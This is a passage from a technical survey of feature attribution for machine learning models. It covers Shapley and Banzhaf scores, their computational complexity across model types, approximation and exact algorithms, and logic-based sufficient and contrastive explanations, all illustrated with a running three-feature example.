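The two values can differ for a classifier with a longer product. If the output is 1 only when all three features are 1, each feature of the instance (1,1,1) has a Shapley value of 7/24 and a Banzhaf value of 9/32. The gap is only about 0.01 because the joint effect of all three features is 1/8.

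All these numbers depend on the eight inputs being equally likely. If x₁ were 1 in 90% of inputs, with the features still independent, A's Shapley values would be (0, 19/40, 1/40). Feature 3 would lose most of its credit because the classifier would rarely use it.

Using a baseline can make a larger difference. With the baseline (0,0,0), the Shapley values are (0, 1/2, 1/2) for A and (−1/2, 0, 1/2) for B. Feature 2 has the largest absolute score for B in the average game, but here it scores 0. Its value is 0 in both B and the baseline, so replacing one with the other never changes the input. Any feature that agrees with the baseline scores 0 for the same reason, however heavily the model relies on it.

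People also disagree about whether the scores should depend on the population. For example, suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of inputs and x₂ is 2 in 10%, the Shapley values for the instance (2,2) are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a violation of symmetry, since the two features play the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues reply that the more unusual value contributes more to the departure from the average. Their reply is convincing for scores that explain such a departure, but it also means that the scores describe the population as well as the model.

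### Scores for a whole model

The scores for A and B each explain one decision. A bank that wants to know which features its classifier relies on in general needs a score for the whole model. A common method is to average the absolute values of the scores over many instances. In the running example, averaging over all eight inputs gives 1/8 for feature 1 and 1/4 for each of the others.

Kulynych and Troncoso (2017), in *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, took a more direct route. They treated a classifier with n binary features as a game in itself, without choosing an instance. A set of features stands for the input that has 1 for those features and 0 for the rest, and its worth is the class of that input. The index of feature i is

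I(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ |f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)|,

where the sum runs over all sets S without i. This is the Banzhaf value except for the absolute value signs. They make no difference in a voting game, but in a classifier, a feature can push some inputs towards class 1 and others towards class 0.

The index is the proportion of all inputs for which changing only feature i changes the class. Mathematicians who study Boolean functions call this the influence of a variable. In the running example, changing x₁ changes the class when x₂ and x₃ differ, changing x₂ does so when x₁ = 1, and changing x₃ does so when x₁ = 0. Each condition holds for half of the inputs, so every feature has an influence of 1/2.

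| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average game, instance A | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Average game, instance B | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| Average absolute score over all eight inputs | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Influence on the classifier | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two rows both describe the whole model, but they give different results for feature 1. A theorem by Karczmarz and colleagues shows when this can happen. They call a function monotone in a feature if raising that feature from 0 to 1 either never lowers the output or never raises it. If all inputs are equally likely and a 0/1 classifier is monotone in a feature, the feature's average absolute score is half its influence. This holds for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and every other weighted average of marginal contributions.

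The proof uses the fact that when feature i joins S, its marginal contribution is half the change in f from flipping i, averaged over all inputs that agree with the instance on S and i. For a monotone function, these changes never have opposite signs, so the absolute value of their average equals the average of their absolute values. Summing over all instances then counts every input equally often, whatever S is, so the weights of the different sets S don't matter as long as they add up to 1.

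The running example is monotone in features 2 and 3, whose average absolute scores are 1/4, half of 1/2. It is not monotone in feature 1, where changes in opposite directions cancel within single instances and lower the average to 1/8.

Kulynych and Troncoso's result about pruning follows from the absolute values in the sum. Since no term is negative, an index of 0 means that every term is 0, so the feature does not change the class of any input. One can therefore fix the feature at any value, or drop it, without changing any classification, though the model's confidence may still change. An ordinary Banzhaf value of 0 does not guarantee this, because positive and negative terms can cancel.

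The guarantee also requires the index to be exactly 0 over all 2ⁿ inputs. A random sample can show that a feature's index is positive, but not that it is 0, because the feature might change the class only for a few inputs outside the sample. A feature that changes the class only for impossible inputs also has a positive index, so the test will keep some features that one could safely drop.

Kulynych and Troncoso computed exact indices for a small neural network trained on heart scans. The dataset has 267 scans with 22 binary features each, and the network classified 86% of the test scans correctly. The indices were very close to the average size of the network's gradients, which measure how fast its output changes with each feature. A version of the index that used only inputs from the dataset highlighted some different features, including one that a logistic regression model had discarded.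 The experiment compared scores but did not test pruning, and results from one small dataset are weak evidence about other models.

Later research on whole-model scores has mostly used Shapley values. One measure, SAGE, divides a model's predictive performance, rather than a single output, among its features. The dispute about unknown features also applies to these scores, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* defines a SAGE score based on the conditional game.

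### Shapley and Banzhaf scores on decision trees

In 2021, Karczmarz and colleagues found only single-dataset studies of Banzhaf scores, and the one comparison with Shapley scores they knew of used a single tree of depth 3. Besides the ensembles mentioned earlier, they trained a single tree on each of their four datasets. The ensembles consisted of fairly shallow trees built one after another by gradient boosting, while the single trees could grow much deeper.

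Both values were computed from the same game, so the differences between them do not come from the treatment of unknown features. The game follows the tree from the top, taking the instance's branch at each node that tests a known feature. At a node that tests an unknown feature, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples went each way. This path-dependent game equals the average game when the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that it gives different scores from the interventional game when features are correlated.

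For each data point, the researchers ranked the features by each value and counted how many swaps of two features would turn one ranking into the other. The table gives the average number of swaps.

| Dataset | Rows × columns | Ensemble: depth limit | Top 3 | Top 10 | Single tree: depth setting | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 × 13 | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
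| NHANES (health survey) | 8,023 × 79 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 304,887 × 14 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 1,543,718 × 647 | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

For the ensembles, the choice of value hardly affects the top three features. In the talk *Can algorithmics be useful in machine learning?*, Sankowski, one of the researchers, says that the top three matched in the same order for 98% of data points. That cannot be true of the flights ensemble, because its average of 0.23 exchanges is too high.

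In the deep trees, the Shapley and Banzhaf values often rank features differently below the top few places. For comparison, two random orderings of ten features differ by about seven swaps on average. Even the scores averaged over the dataset differed considerably for the insurance tree.

The researchers had hypothesized that both values rank features in the same order, and they acknowledged that the results on deep trees seemed to refute this. They suspected rounding errors in the Shapley scores. To check, they built an artificial tree in which only one feature has any effect, so that the correct scores are known. At a depth of about 50, the errors in the Shapley scores had grown to about 1, while those in the Banzhaf scores were negligible. Two programs for computing Shapley scores also gave visibly different results for some data points in the insurance tree.

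*Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, argues for the Banzhaf value because it is less sensitive to rounding and faster to compute than the Shapley value. However, the rounding problem seems to come from the TreeSHAP algorithm, not from the Shapley value itself. Sankowski explains that TreeSHAP loses precision when it subtracts almost equal intermediate results, and that a much slower Shapley algorithm without subtraction was about as accurate as the one for Banzhaf values.

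Since then, *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) has presented a numerically stable algorithm for Shapley values on trees, which weakens this argument for Banzhaf. Finding out how much of the disagreement is real would require repeating the deep-tree comparison with such an algorithm.

Other recent methods can compute either value. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) converts decision trees into weighted logical formulas and computes both values from them. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) covers weighted Banzhaf values, where every other feature is present with a chosen probability p instead of 1/2, and extends them to the joint effects of several features.

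## The difficulty of computing Shapley and Banzhaf scores

The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas average a feature's contributions over 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of other features, yet programs compute both values exactly for large ensembles of decision trees. Nobody knows a fast exact method for logistic regression, a seemingly simpler model, and there are good reasons to think that none exists. The tree ensemble is easier because its output is easier to average. If the features are independent, computing either score in the average game is about as hard as computing the model's expected output.

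### From expected values to scores and back

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved this equivalence for SHAP scores. One half of the proof uses efficiency. The SHAP scores of an instance x add up to f(x) − E[f], where E[f] is the model's expected output, so

E[f] = f(x) − the sum of the scores.

In the running example, instance A gives 1 − (0 + 3/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. A fast program for the scores therefore also gives a fast way to compute the expected output, as long as the model itself runs quickly.

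The other half is harder, because a score depends on exponentially many averages. Changing the population makes it possible to handle many sets of features at once. Suppose each feature other than i is revealed independently with probability q. A revealed feature takes the instance's value, and an unrevealed one takes a random value from the population. If a feature has the instance's value with probability p in the population, it now has that value with probability q + (1 − q)p. The features are still independent, so the average worth of a randomly revealed set is the model's expected output in one reweighted population.

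Now compute this expected output twice, once with feature i fixed at the instance's value and once with feature i drawn from the original population. The difference, M(q), is i's expected marginal contribution when every other feature is present with probability q. Sorting the sets by size gives

M(q) = Σ cₖ qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to n − 1, and cₖ is the sum of i's marginal contributions to all sets of k features. The numbers cₖ are unknown, but computing M(q) for n different values of q below 1 gives n linear equations for them. The equations have exactly one solution, for the same reason that n points determine a polynomial of degree n − 1. The Shapley value is then the sum of the cₖ, each multiplied by k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!. The whole procedure uses 2n expected values.

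For feature 2 in instance A, n is 3, so three values of q are enough. The other two features have the value 1 in A, and each is 1 in half of the population.

| q | Probability that x₁ = 1 (same for x₃) | Expected class with x₂ = 1 | Expected class with x₂ random | M(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 9/16 | 3/8 |
| 2/3 | 5/6 | 35/36 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

Solving the three equations gives c₀ = 1/4, c₁ = 3/4 and c₂ = 1/2. With the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the score is 1/12 + 1/8 + 1/6 = 3/8, as before. Using the formula directly is easier for three features, since there are only four sets to check. With 30 features, though, the formula for a single score has more than 500 million terms, while this method needs 60 expected values.

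The method requires the model's expected output under several reweighted distributions as well as the original one. Scores may therefore be hard to compute even for a model whose expected output is easy to compute under one distribution.

### Two expected values for Banzhaf

The Banzhaf value is M(1/2), because its definition has every other feature present with probability 1/2. We can therefore compute it without solving any equations. For feature 2 in instance A, the row for q = 1/2 gives 15/16 − 9/16 = 3/8.

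Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, proved that two expected values are enough to compute the Banzhaf value and every other score in which each feature is present with its own fixed probability. With 20 features, each score needs two expected values instead of the 40 that interpolation uses for a Shapley value. This doesn't help when a model's expected values are too hard to compute, because the difference between two of them is then too hard to compute as well.

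They also extended the equivalence to scores that weight each set of features according to its size alone. Computing such a score from expected values works as it does for Shapley, since the numbers cₖ are the same and only their weights change. (The Shapley weight printed just before their theorem has (n − 1)! in the denominator, which should be n!, as it is in their introduction.)

Computing the expected value from the scores requires a new argument, because Banzhaf scores need not add up to f(x) − E[f]. Barceló and colleagues add up the scores of all features in each of n reweighted populations and solve another system of linear equations, in which E[f] is one of the unknowns. They prove that the system has a unique solution whenever the score gives positive weight to a feature's contribution to the empty set. Both scores meet this condition, since the weight is 1/n for Shapley and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹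 for Banzhaf.

Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a score that counts only what a feature adds when all the other features are known is easy to compute even when the expected output is intractable. For a binary feature, it takes two runs of the model, one on the instance and one on the instance with that feature flipped. It is an open question which other scores that ignore the empty set are easier to compute than the expected output.

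The same techniques also work for scores for the interaction of several features. For a group of m features in a model with n features, a size-based score can be computed from (n − m + 1)(m + 1) expected values, and a Banzhaf-type score from 2ᵐ, regardless of n.

### Which models are easy to average?

The equivalence turns a question about game theory into one that computer scientists had already answered for many models. The table shows how hard it is to compute exact Shapley and Banzhaf scores when the features are independent.

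| Model | Exact scores | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial time | The average output is the output for the average input. |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | Every input follows one path, so the average is a sum over the leaves. |
| Ensemble that averages its trees | polynomial time | The average of the ensemble is the average of the trees' averages. |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | polynomial time | Probabilities add at "or" gates and multiply at "and" gates. |
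| Ensemble whose trees take a majority vote | #P-hard | The vote cannot be averaged tree by tree. |
| Logistic regression | #P-hard | Its average can encode a hard counting problem about sums. |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | #P-hard | A single unit is already a logistic regression. |
| CNF or DNF formula | #P-hard | The average counts the formula's solutions. |

Most of these results come from Van den Broeck and colleagues. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) give the result on majority votes in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, where they also stress the contrast with ensembles that average their trees. Scores for the same trees can therefore be easy or hard to compute, depending on whether one explains the average of their outputs or the class that wins the vote.

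The Banzhaf value is also faster to compute in practice for tree ensembles. For T trees with at most L leaves each and a maximum depth of D, the original TreeSHAP algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to TLD² (plus n). Karczmarz and colleagues reduced this to TLD for Shapley values and to TL for Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf bound is the best possible, since reading the ensemble takes about TL steps. In their experiments, the new algorithms were up to about ten times faster.

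**Circuits.** A Boolean circuit computes a class from the features using "and", "or" and "not" gates. It is deterministic if no input makes two branches of the same "or" gate true, and decomposable if the branches of an "and" gate never share a feature. The running example, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), is deterministic because one branch requires x₁ = 1 and the other x₁ = 0, and decomposable because each "and" gate joins two different features. If all inputs are equally likely, each branch is true with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and the expected class is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

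The properties depend on how the classifier is written. Adding a third branch, x₂ ∧ x₃, changes no classification, but now (1,1,1) makes two branches true at once, so adding the branch probabilities would wrongly give 3/4. One can also write the same classifier as (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃). Both branches of the "and" then contain x₁, so multiplying their probabilities would wrongly give 9/16.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes SHAP scores on such circuits without interpolation. It works upwards from the features. At every gate and for every number k, it stores the sum of the gate's expected outputs over all sets of k known features. For a "not" gate, it subtracts the input's sum from the number of such sets. For an "or" gate, it adds the sums of the branches, with a correction if they contain different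 features. For an "and" gate, it multiplies sums from the two branches for every way of splitting k between them. The algorithm stores at most n + 1 numbers per gate instead of 2ⁿ, and its running time grows with the size of the circuit times n².

One example is a circuit that accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and a paper has everything except the deep result. The Shapley scores are then 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 each for the new framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing deep result. They add up to 11/16, the difference between the circuit's output for this paper, which is 1, and its average output over all possible papers, which is 5/16.

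Decision trees and ordered decision diagrams are special cases of these circuits, which can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. However, the scores can be hard to compute even on these circuits when a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the class and 0 otherwise.

Neither decomposability nor determinism alone is enough to make SHAP scores easy to compute. Any "and" gate can be rebuilt from "or" and "not" gates, and a circuit without "and" gates is automatically decomposable. If decomposability were enough, SHAP scores would therefore be easy to compute for all circuits, and so would the number of solutions. The same argument works for determinism with "and" and "or" gates swapped.

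**Formulas.** A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of "and"s, like the running example, and one in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of "or"s. When all inputs are equally likely, E[f] times 2ⁿ is the number of inputs in class 1. Counting these inputs is #P-hard for both kinds of formula, even if no feature is negated and each bracket contains only two features. Computing SHAP scores is therefore #P-hard too.

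**Logistic regression** turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability with an S-shaped function. Van den Broeck and colleagues call the hardness of computing Shapley scores for this model the more surprising result. They prove it by reduction from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. The result holds even if all inputs are equally likely.

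In practice, the scores can be easier to compute. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can add one feature at a time and keep a table of the probability of every possible sum, so the problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. Another option is to explain the weighted sum, which is the logarithm of the odds, instead of the probability. The sum is a linear model, so its scores are easy to compute, but they don't show how many percentage points a missed payment added to an applicant's risk.

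### When features depend on each other

The reweighting argument requires the features to be independent. If they are correlated, revealing one feature in the conditional game changes the distribution of the others, so we can no longer average over many sets by switching to a single reweighted population of independent features.

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard even for a model that only outputs the value of one feature, when the population follows a naive Bayes distribution. In their distribution, this feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent of each other. This is one of the simplest kinds of dependence.

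They obtain a similar result when the population is a dataset in which each row is equally likely. Computing the expected output then takes one pass through the rows, but computing the scores in the conditional game is #P-hard, so the equivalence between scores and expected values fails. No repair of TreeSHAP could therefore make it compute these conditional scores exactly in polynomial time, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

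Later work showed that SHAP scores can sometimes be computed in polynomial time even when features are dependent. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) do this for decision trees and some other models, assuming that the features form a chain in which each value depends only on the one before. They describe this as the first positive result that does not require independent features.

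Marzouk and colleagues then compared the conditional game with the interventional and baseline games. They also considered hidden Markov models, in which the chain's states are unobserved and each feature depends on the current state. For a single decision tree, the results are as follows.

| Distribution of the features | Conditional game | Interventional game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | polynomial time | polynomial time |
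| Chain of observed values | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Rows of a dataset | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Hidden Markov model | #P-hard | polynomial time |

The entry for datasets follows from the earlier observation that interventional scores are averages of baseline scores, here with one baseline per row. In a baseline game, each feature takes either the instance's value or the row's. If we reveal the features independently, their values are also independent, so the earlier argument applies to each row.

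Scores in the interventional and baseline games also remain easy to compute for linear regression and for ensembles that average their trees. For neural networks and majority-vote ensembles, however, Marzouk and colleagues prove hardness even in the baseline game, where there is no population to average over.

These results give the interventional game a practical advantage, whether or not it is the right one to use. An analyst who wants conditional scores for a tree will usually have to approximate them or make assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

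### How good can an approximation be?

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value. It draws a random order of the features and a random input from the population, then replaces the input's values for the features that come before i with the instance's values. It runs the model twice, once with the instance's value for i and once with the random input's value, and records the difference. If the features are independent, the expected difference equals i's SHAP score, so the average over many draws approaches that score. The same procedure estimates the Banzhaf value if coin tosses, rather than a random order, decide which of the other features get the instance's values.

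If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, every recorded difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random numbers, then guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

(2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

draws. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, about 74,000 draws are enough. The number of features does not appear in the formula, and neither does the type of model. It applies to a logistic regression or a neural network just as well as to a tree. Exact scores may be #P-hard, but nothing prevents anyone from computing them to two decimal places.

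The guarantee is less useful for small scores. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a score of 0.4, but it can make a score of 0.005 look like zero or reverse its sign. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. One might therefore prefer a relative guarantee, such as an estimate within 10% of the true score.

Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, this is impossible for DNF formulas at any percentage below 100. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering "yes", and most researchers believe that it is smaller than NP. By contrast, the number of solutions of a DNF formula does have a fast approximation with a relative guarantee. SHAP scores are harder to approximate because they depend on differences between averages, and when two averages are almost equal, a small relative error in each can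 be much larger than their difference.

The proof starts from any DNF formula φ and adds a new feature x to form φ ∨ x. For an instance with x = 1, knowing x guarantees class 1. If φ is true for every input, the class is 1 regardless of x, so the score of x is 0. If φ is false for even one input, the score is positive. An estimate within 10% of the true score must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so we could use it to determine whether φ is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

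Suppose φ has 20 features and is false for only one input, which differs from the instance in all 20. Then x contributes only when it is added to the empty set, and its score is 1/(21 · 2²¹), or about 0.00000002. The sampling estimator will almost certainly return 0, which is accurate enough for most purposes but not for someone who needs to know whether x can ever matter.

Arenas and colleagues show that the difficulty remains for formulas without negation, even if every "and" contains at most two features. These formulas need a different proof because it is easy to check whether they are always true. The proof is much longer and starts from the difficulty of estimating the size of the largest clique in a graph, that is, the largest group of points that are all connected to each other. They also prove, under a similar assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide which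 of two features in a negation-free DNF formula has the higher score.

All these hardness results rest on assumptions such as P ≠ NP and NP ≠ RP, which are still open. They do not rest on the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Commonly used estimators are more refined than the simple one. KernelSHAP, from the SHAP tool, samples sets of features and fits the constrained linear approximation whose exact solution is the Shapley value. It often gives more accurate estimates for the same number of model runs, but Marzouk and colleagues point out that its explanations have no formal guarantees. Researchers mostly judge the accuracy of such estimators by experiment, which requires exact scores for comparison. For neural networks, exact scores have been available only for small numbers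 of features.

### Provable bounds for neural networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact scores for larger networks by dealing with whole groups of feature sets at once. The algorithm starts with all the sets that feature i can join, and calculates a lower and an upper bound on i's marginal contribution to any of them. It then picks another feature, splits the group into the sets with and without that feature, and bounds the contribution in each half. It repeats this wherever the remaining uncertainty is greatest.

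The bounds come from software for neural network verification, developed to prove that a network's output stays within some range for all inputs in a region. Such software passes intervals, or pairs of linear functions, through the network layer by layer. The algorithm multiplies the bounds for each group by the group's total Shapley weight and adds up the results, which gives guaranteed bounds on the score. If the splits so far have decided s features and included r of them in the sets, the group's weight is 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s.

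The running example shows why this can save work, although it is not a neural network. In instance A, feature 2 adds either 1/4 or 1/2, depending on the set it joins, so its score must lie between these numbers. Splitting on feature 1 separates the two cases, because feature 2 adds 1/4 to every set without feature 1 and 1/2 to every set with it. Each group has weight 1/2, so the score is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. The algorithm can stop without splitting on feature 3.

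In the worst case, the algorithm has to split until every group contains a single set, which takes exponential time. For a linear model, it needs no splits. Networks with the common ReLU activation function are linear within each of many regions, so the algorithm works well when a few splits are enough to place each group within one region.

Boetius and colleagues tested it on networks trained on tabular data, using the interventional game with 100 background rows. They compared it with the SHAP tool's exact method, which goes through every set of features. The table gives median times for some of the datasets. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output, and a dash means the method ran out of memory or exceeded ten minutes.

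| Dataset | Sets of features | SHAP tool, exact | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2²⁰ | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Auto | 2²⁵ | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | – | 13 s | – | – |

Going through all the sets is faster for up to about a million sets, but it ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP found exact scores for up to 25 features. The result for Sonar is weaker than it sounds, because with 60 features sharing the credit, many scores may well be smaller than 10% of the output, and bounds this wide might not show whether such a score is positive. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, the algorithm found no tight bounds.

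The number of features is a poor guide to the running time. In another test, a network that recognises handwritten digits received an image divided into 64 squares, which served as the features. The test used a baseline game in which unknown squares were set to zero. There are 2⁶⁴ sets of squares, more than 10¹⁹, but the algorithm found all the exact scores in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for very many of the sets. The running time also depends on the activation function. On a dataset about mushrooms, exact scores took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with the smoother tanh function. Bounds within 1% took 20 and 37 seconds respectively.

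Sampling is still much faster for a rough answer. A single run of KernelSHAP took far less time than Verified SHAP, but it gave no indication of the error, and it ran out of memory before reaching the same accuracy. Repeating the largest possible run 100 times to see how much the estimates varied took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, compared with 25 seconds for the exact scores.

Boetius and colleagues also used the exact scores to compare the estimators with each other. LeverageSHAP, a recent alternative to KernelSHAP, was the more accurate of the two, as earlier studies had found for fewer features. TreeMSR, another recent estimator, was accurate on some datasets and inaccurate on others. Earlier results on tree models had not suggested this variation.

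### The SHAP tool against exact scores

Huang and Marques-Silva checked the SHAP tool on models for which exact scores are easy to compute. They trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 binary features and converted them into deterministic and decomposable circuits. To give the tool and the exact algorithm the same population, they sampled inputs uniformly and passed this sample to the tool as its dataset. They compared the two sets of scores for all 3,200 possible inputs.

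The tool's scores essentially never equalled the exact ones. Some difference was to be expected, since a random sample is never perfectly uniform, so the researchers instead counted the pairs of features that the tool ranked in the wrong order.

| Wrong pairs | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 113 | 3.53% |
| at most 2 | 492 | 15.38% |
| at most 4 | 941 | 29.41% |
| at most 8 | 2,254 | 70.44% |
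| at most 12 | 3,034 | 94.81% |

Every pair was in the right order for only 3.53% of the instances, all from two of the six datasets. Six features form 15 pairs and ten features form 45, so eight wrong pairs are more than half of the pairs with six features but about 18% with ten.

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that the tool is flawed as a way of measuring feature importance in line with exact Shapley values. The experiment shows that its rankings can be unreliable even for very small models. But counting wrongly ordered pairs gives a swap of two almost equal scores the same weight as a swap of the most and least important features. Without the sizes of the errors, it is hard to tell how often the tool would have misled anyone about the features that matter most. The results also don't carry over directly to other models or estimators. For decision trees with independent features, at least,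 exact algorithms are fast enough to make estimates unnecessary.

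## Sufficient reasons and prime implicants

Logic-based explanations depend only on whether the class can change, whereas a SHAP score depends on how often it changes as features become known or unknown. A single input with a different class can disqualify a set of features as an explanation, however unlikely that input is. The computational task is therefore to search for a counterexample rather than compute an average.

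### Sets that guarantee a class and sets that can change it

Let x be the instance, c its class and N the set of all features. A set S of features is sufficient if every input z that agrees with x on S has class c:

∀z: (z_S = x_S) → f(z) = c.

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped.

A contrastive explanation is about what would have to be different for the class to change. Changing the features in a set Y can alter the class if some input z agrees with x everywhere outside Y and has another class:

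∃z: (z_{N∖Y} = x_{N∖Y}) ∧ f(z) ≠ c.

Y is a contrastive explanation if no proper subset of Y has this property. The table lists both kinds of explanation for the running example, in which the class is x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0.

| Instance | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1,1,1), class 1 | {1,2} and {2,3} | {2} and {1,3} |
| B: (1,0,1), class 0 | {1,2} | {1} and {2} |

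In A, changing x₂ alone gives (1,0,1), which has class 0. Changing only x₁ or only x₃ leaves the class unchanged, but changing both gives (0,1,0), which also has class 0.

A sufficient reason need not be the smallest one. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes a college applicant whose rejection has two sufficient reasons. One is a failed essay and a failed interview. The other is a failed interview, an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average. Although the second is longer, both qualify because neither contains the other.

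The names for these sets vary. Shih and colleagues called sufficient reasons "PI-explanations", and Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, preferred the newer name "sufficient reason". Researchers who work with automated solvers mostly use "abductive explanation" (AXp), and call any sufficient set a "weak abductive explanation". Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use "sufficient reason" for every sufficient set, minimal or not. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, extends the definitions to models that predict a number, by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

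### Prime implicants

An implicant of a formula is a combination of feature values that makes the formula true whatever the other values are. It is prime if leaving out any of its values would destroy this guarantee. The running example has three prime implicants for each class:

- class 1: x₁ ∧ x₂, ¬x₁ ∧ x₃, and x₂ ∧ x₃
- class 0: x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, and ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃

Prime implicants describe the classifier as a whole. A sufficient reason is a prime implicant for the predicted class whose values all match the instance. Instance A has two sufficient reasons, x₁ ∧ x₂ and x₂ ∧ x₃. Instance B has only x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, because the other two prime implicants for class 0 require x₃ = 0.

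Without this condition, an explanation could cite features the person does not have. Darwiche and Hirth's example is a classifier that admits any student who has passed the entrance exam and has a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg has passed the exam, applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. The exam and high grades form a prime implicant, but they cannot explain Greg's admission. His sufficient reasons are the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience.

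The prime implicant x₂ ∧ x₃ is redundant in a formula for class 1, because every input with x₂ = x₃ = 1 also satisfies one of the other two prime implicants. An engineer simplifying a circuit would leave it out. Darwiche and Hirth warn that leaving out redundant prime implicants can make explanations incomplete. Here, the explanation would not show that A keeps its class even if x₁ changes.

The complete reason for a decision is the "or" of all its sufficient reasons. For A, this is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), which simplifies to x₂ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃). The two parts of the simplified formula, x₂ and x₁ ∨ x₃, contain the same features as A's contrastive explanations, {2} and {1,3}.

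### Finding one reason by deletion

If a set is sufficient, adding features to it leaves it sufficient, because fewer inputs agree with the instance on the larger set. This makes it possible to find a sufficient reason with a simple algorithm, which Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, presents in a general form:

1. Start with all the features, which together always guarantee the class.
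2. Pick a feature that has not yet had its turn and remove it.
3. Use a solver to search for an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but has a different class.
4. If there is no such input, leave the feature out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has had one turn.

The solver, a program for satisfiability or numerical constraints, works on a logical description of the classifier. The algorithm calls it once per feature. A feature that the algorithm puts back never needs to be tested again, because if the other remaining features did not guarantee the class, a subset of them cannot guarantee it either.

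The result can depend on the order. The table shows two runs on instance A.

| Order | Feature removed | Remaining set | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | none | leave out 1 |
| | 2 | {3} | (1,0,1) | restore 2 |
| | 3 | {2} | (0,1,0) | restore 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | {1,2} | none | leave out 3 |
| | 2 | {1} | (1,0,0) | restore 2 |
| | 1 | {2} | (0,1,0) | restore 1 |

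The first order gives {2,3} and the second gives {1,2}. Both answers are correct, but someone who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the missing feature did not matter. If an applicant would rather hear about some facts than others, the program can use an order that tries to remove the less interesting ones first.

The same algorithm finds contrastive explanations if step 3 is changed. It then starts with all features free to vary and fixes a feature at its value in the instance whenever the remaining free features can still change the class.

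### Hitting every contrastive explanation

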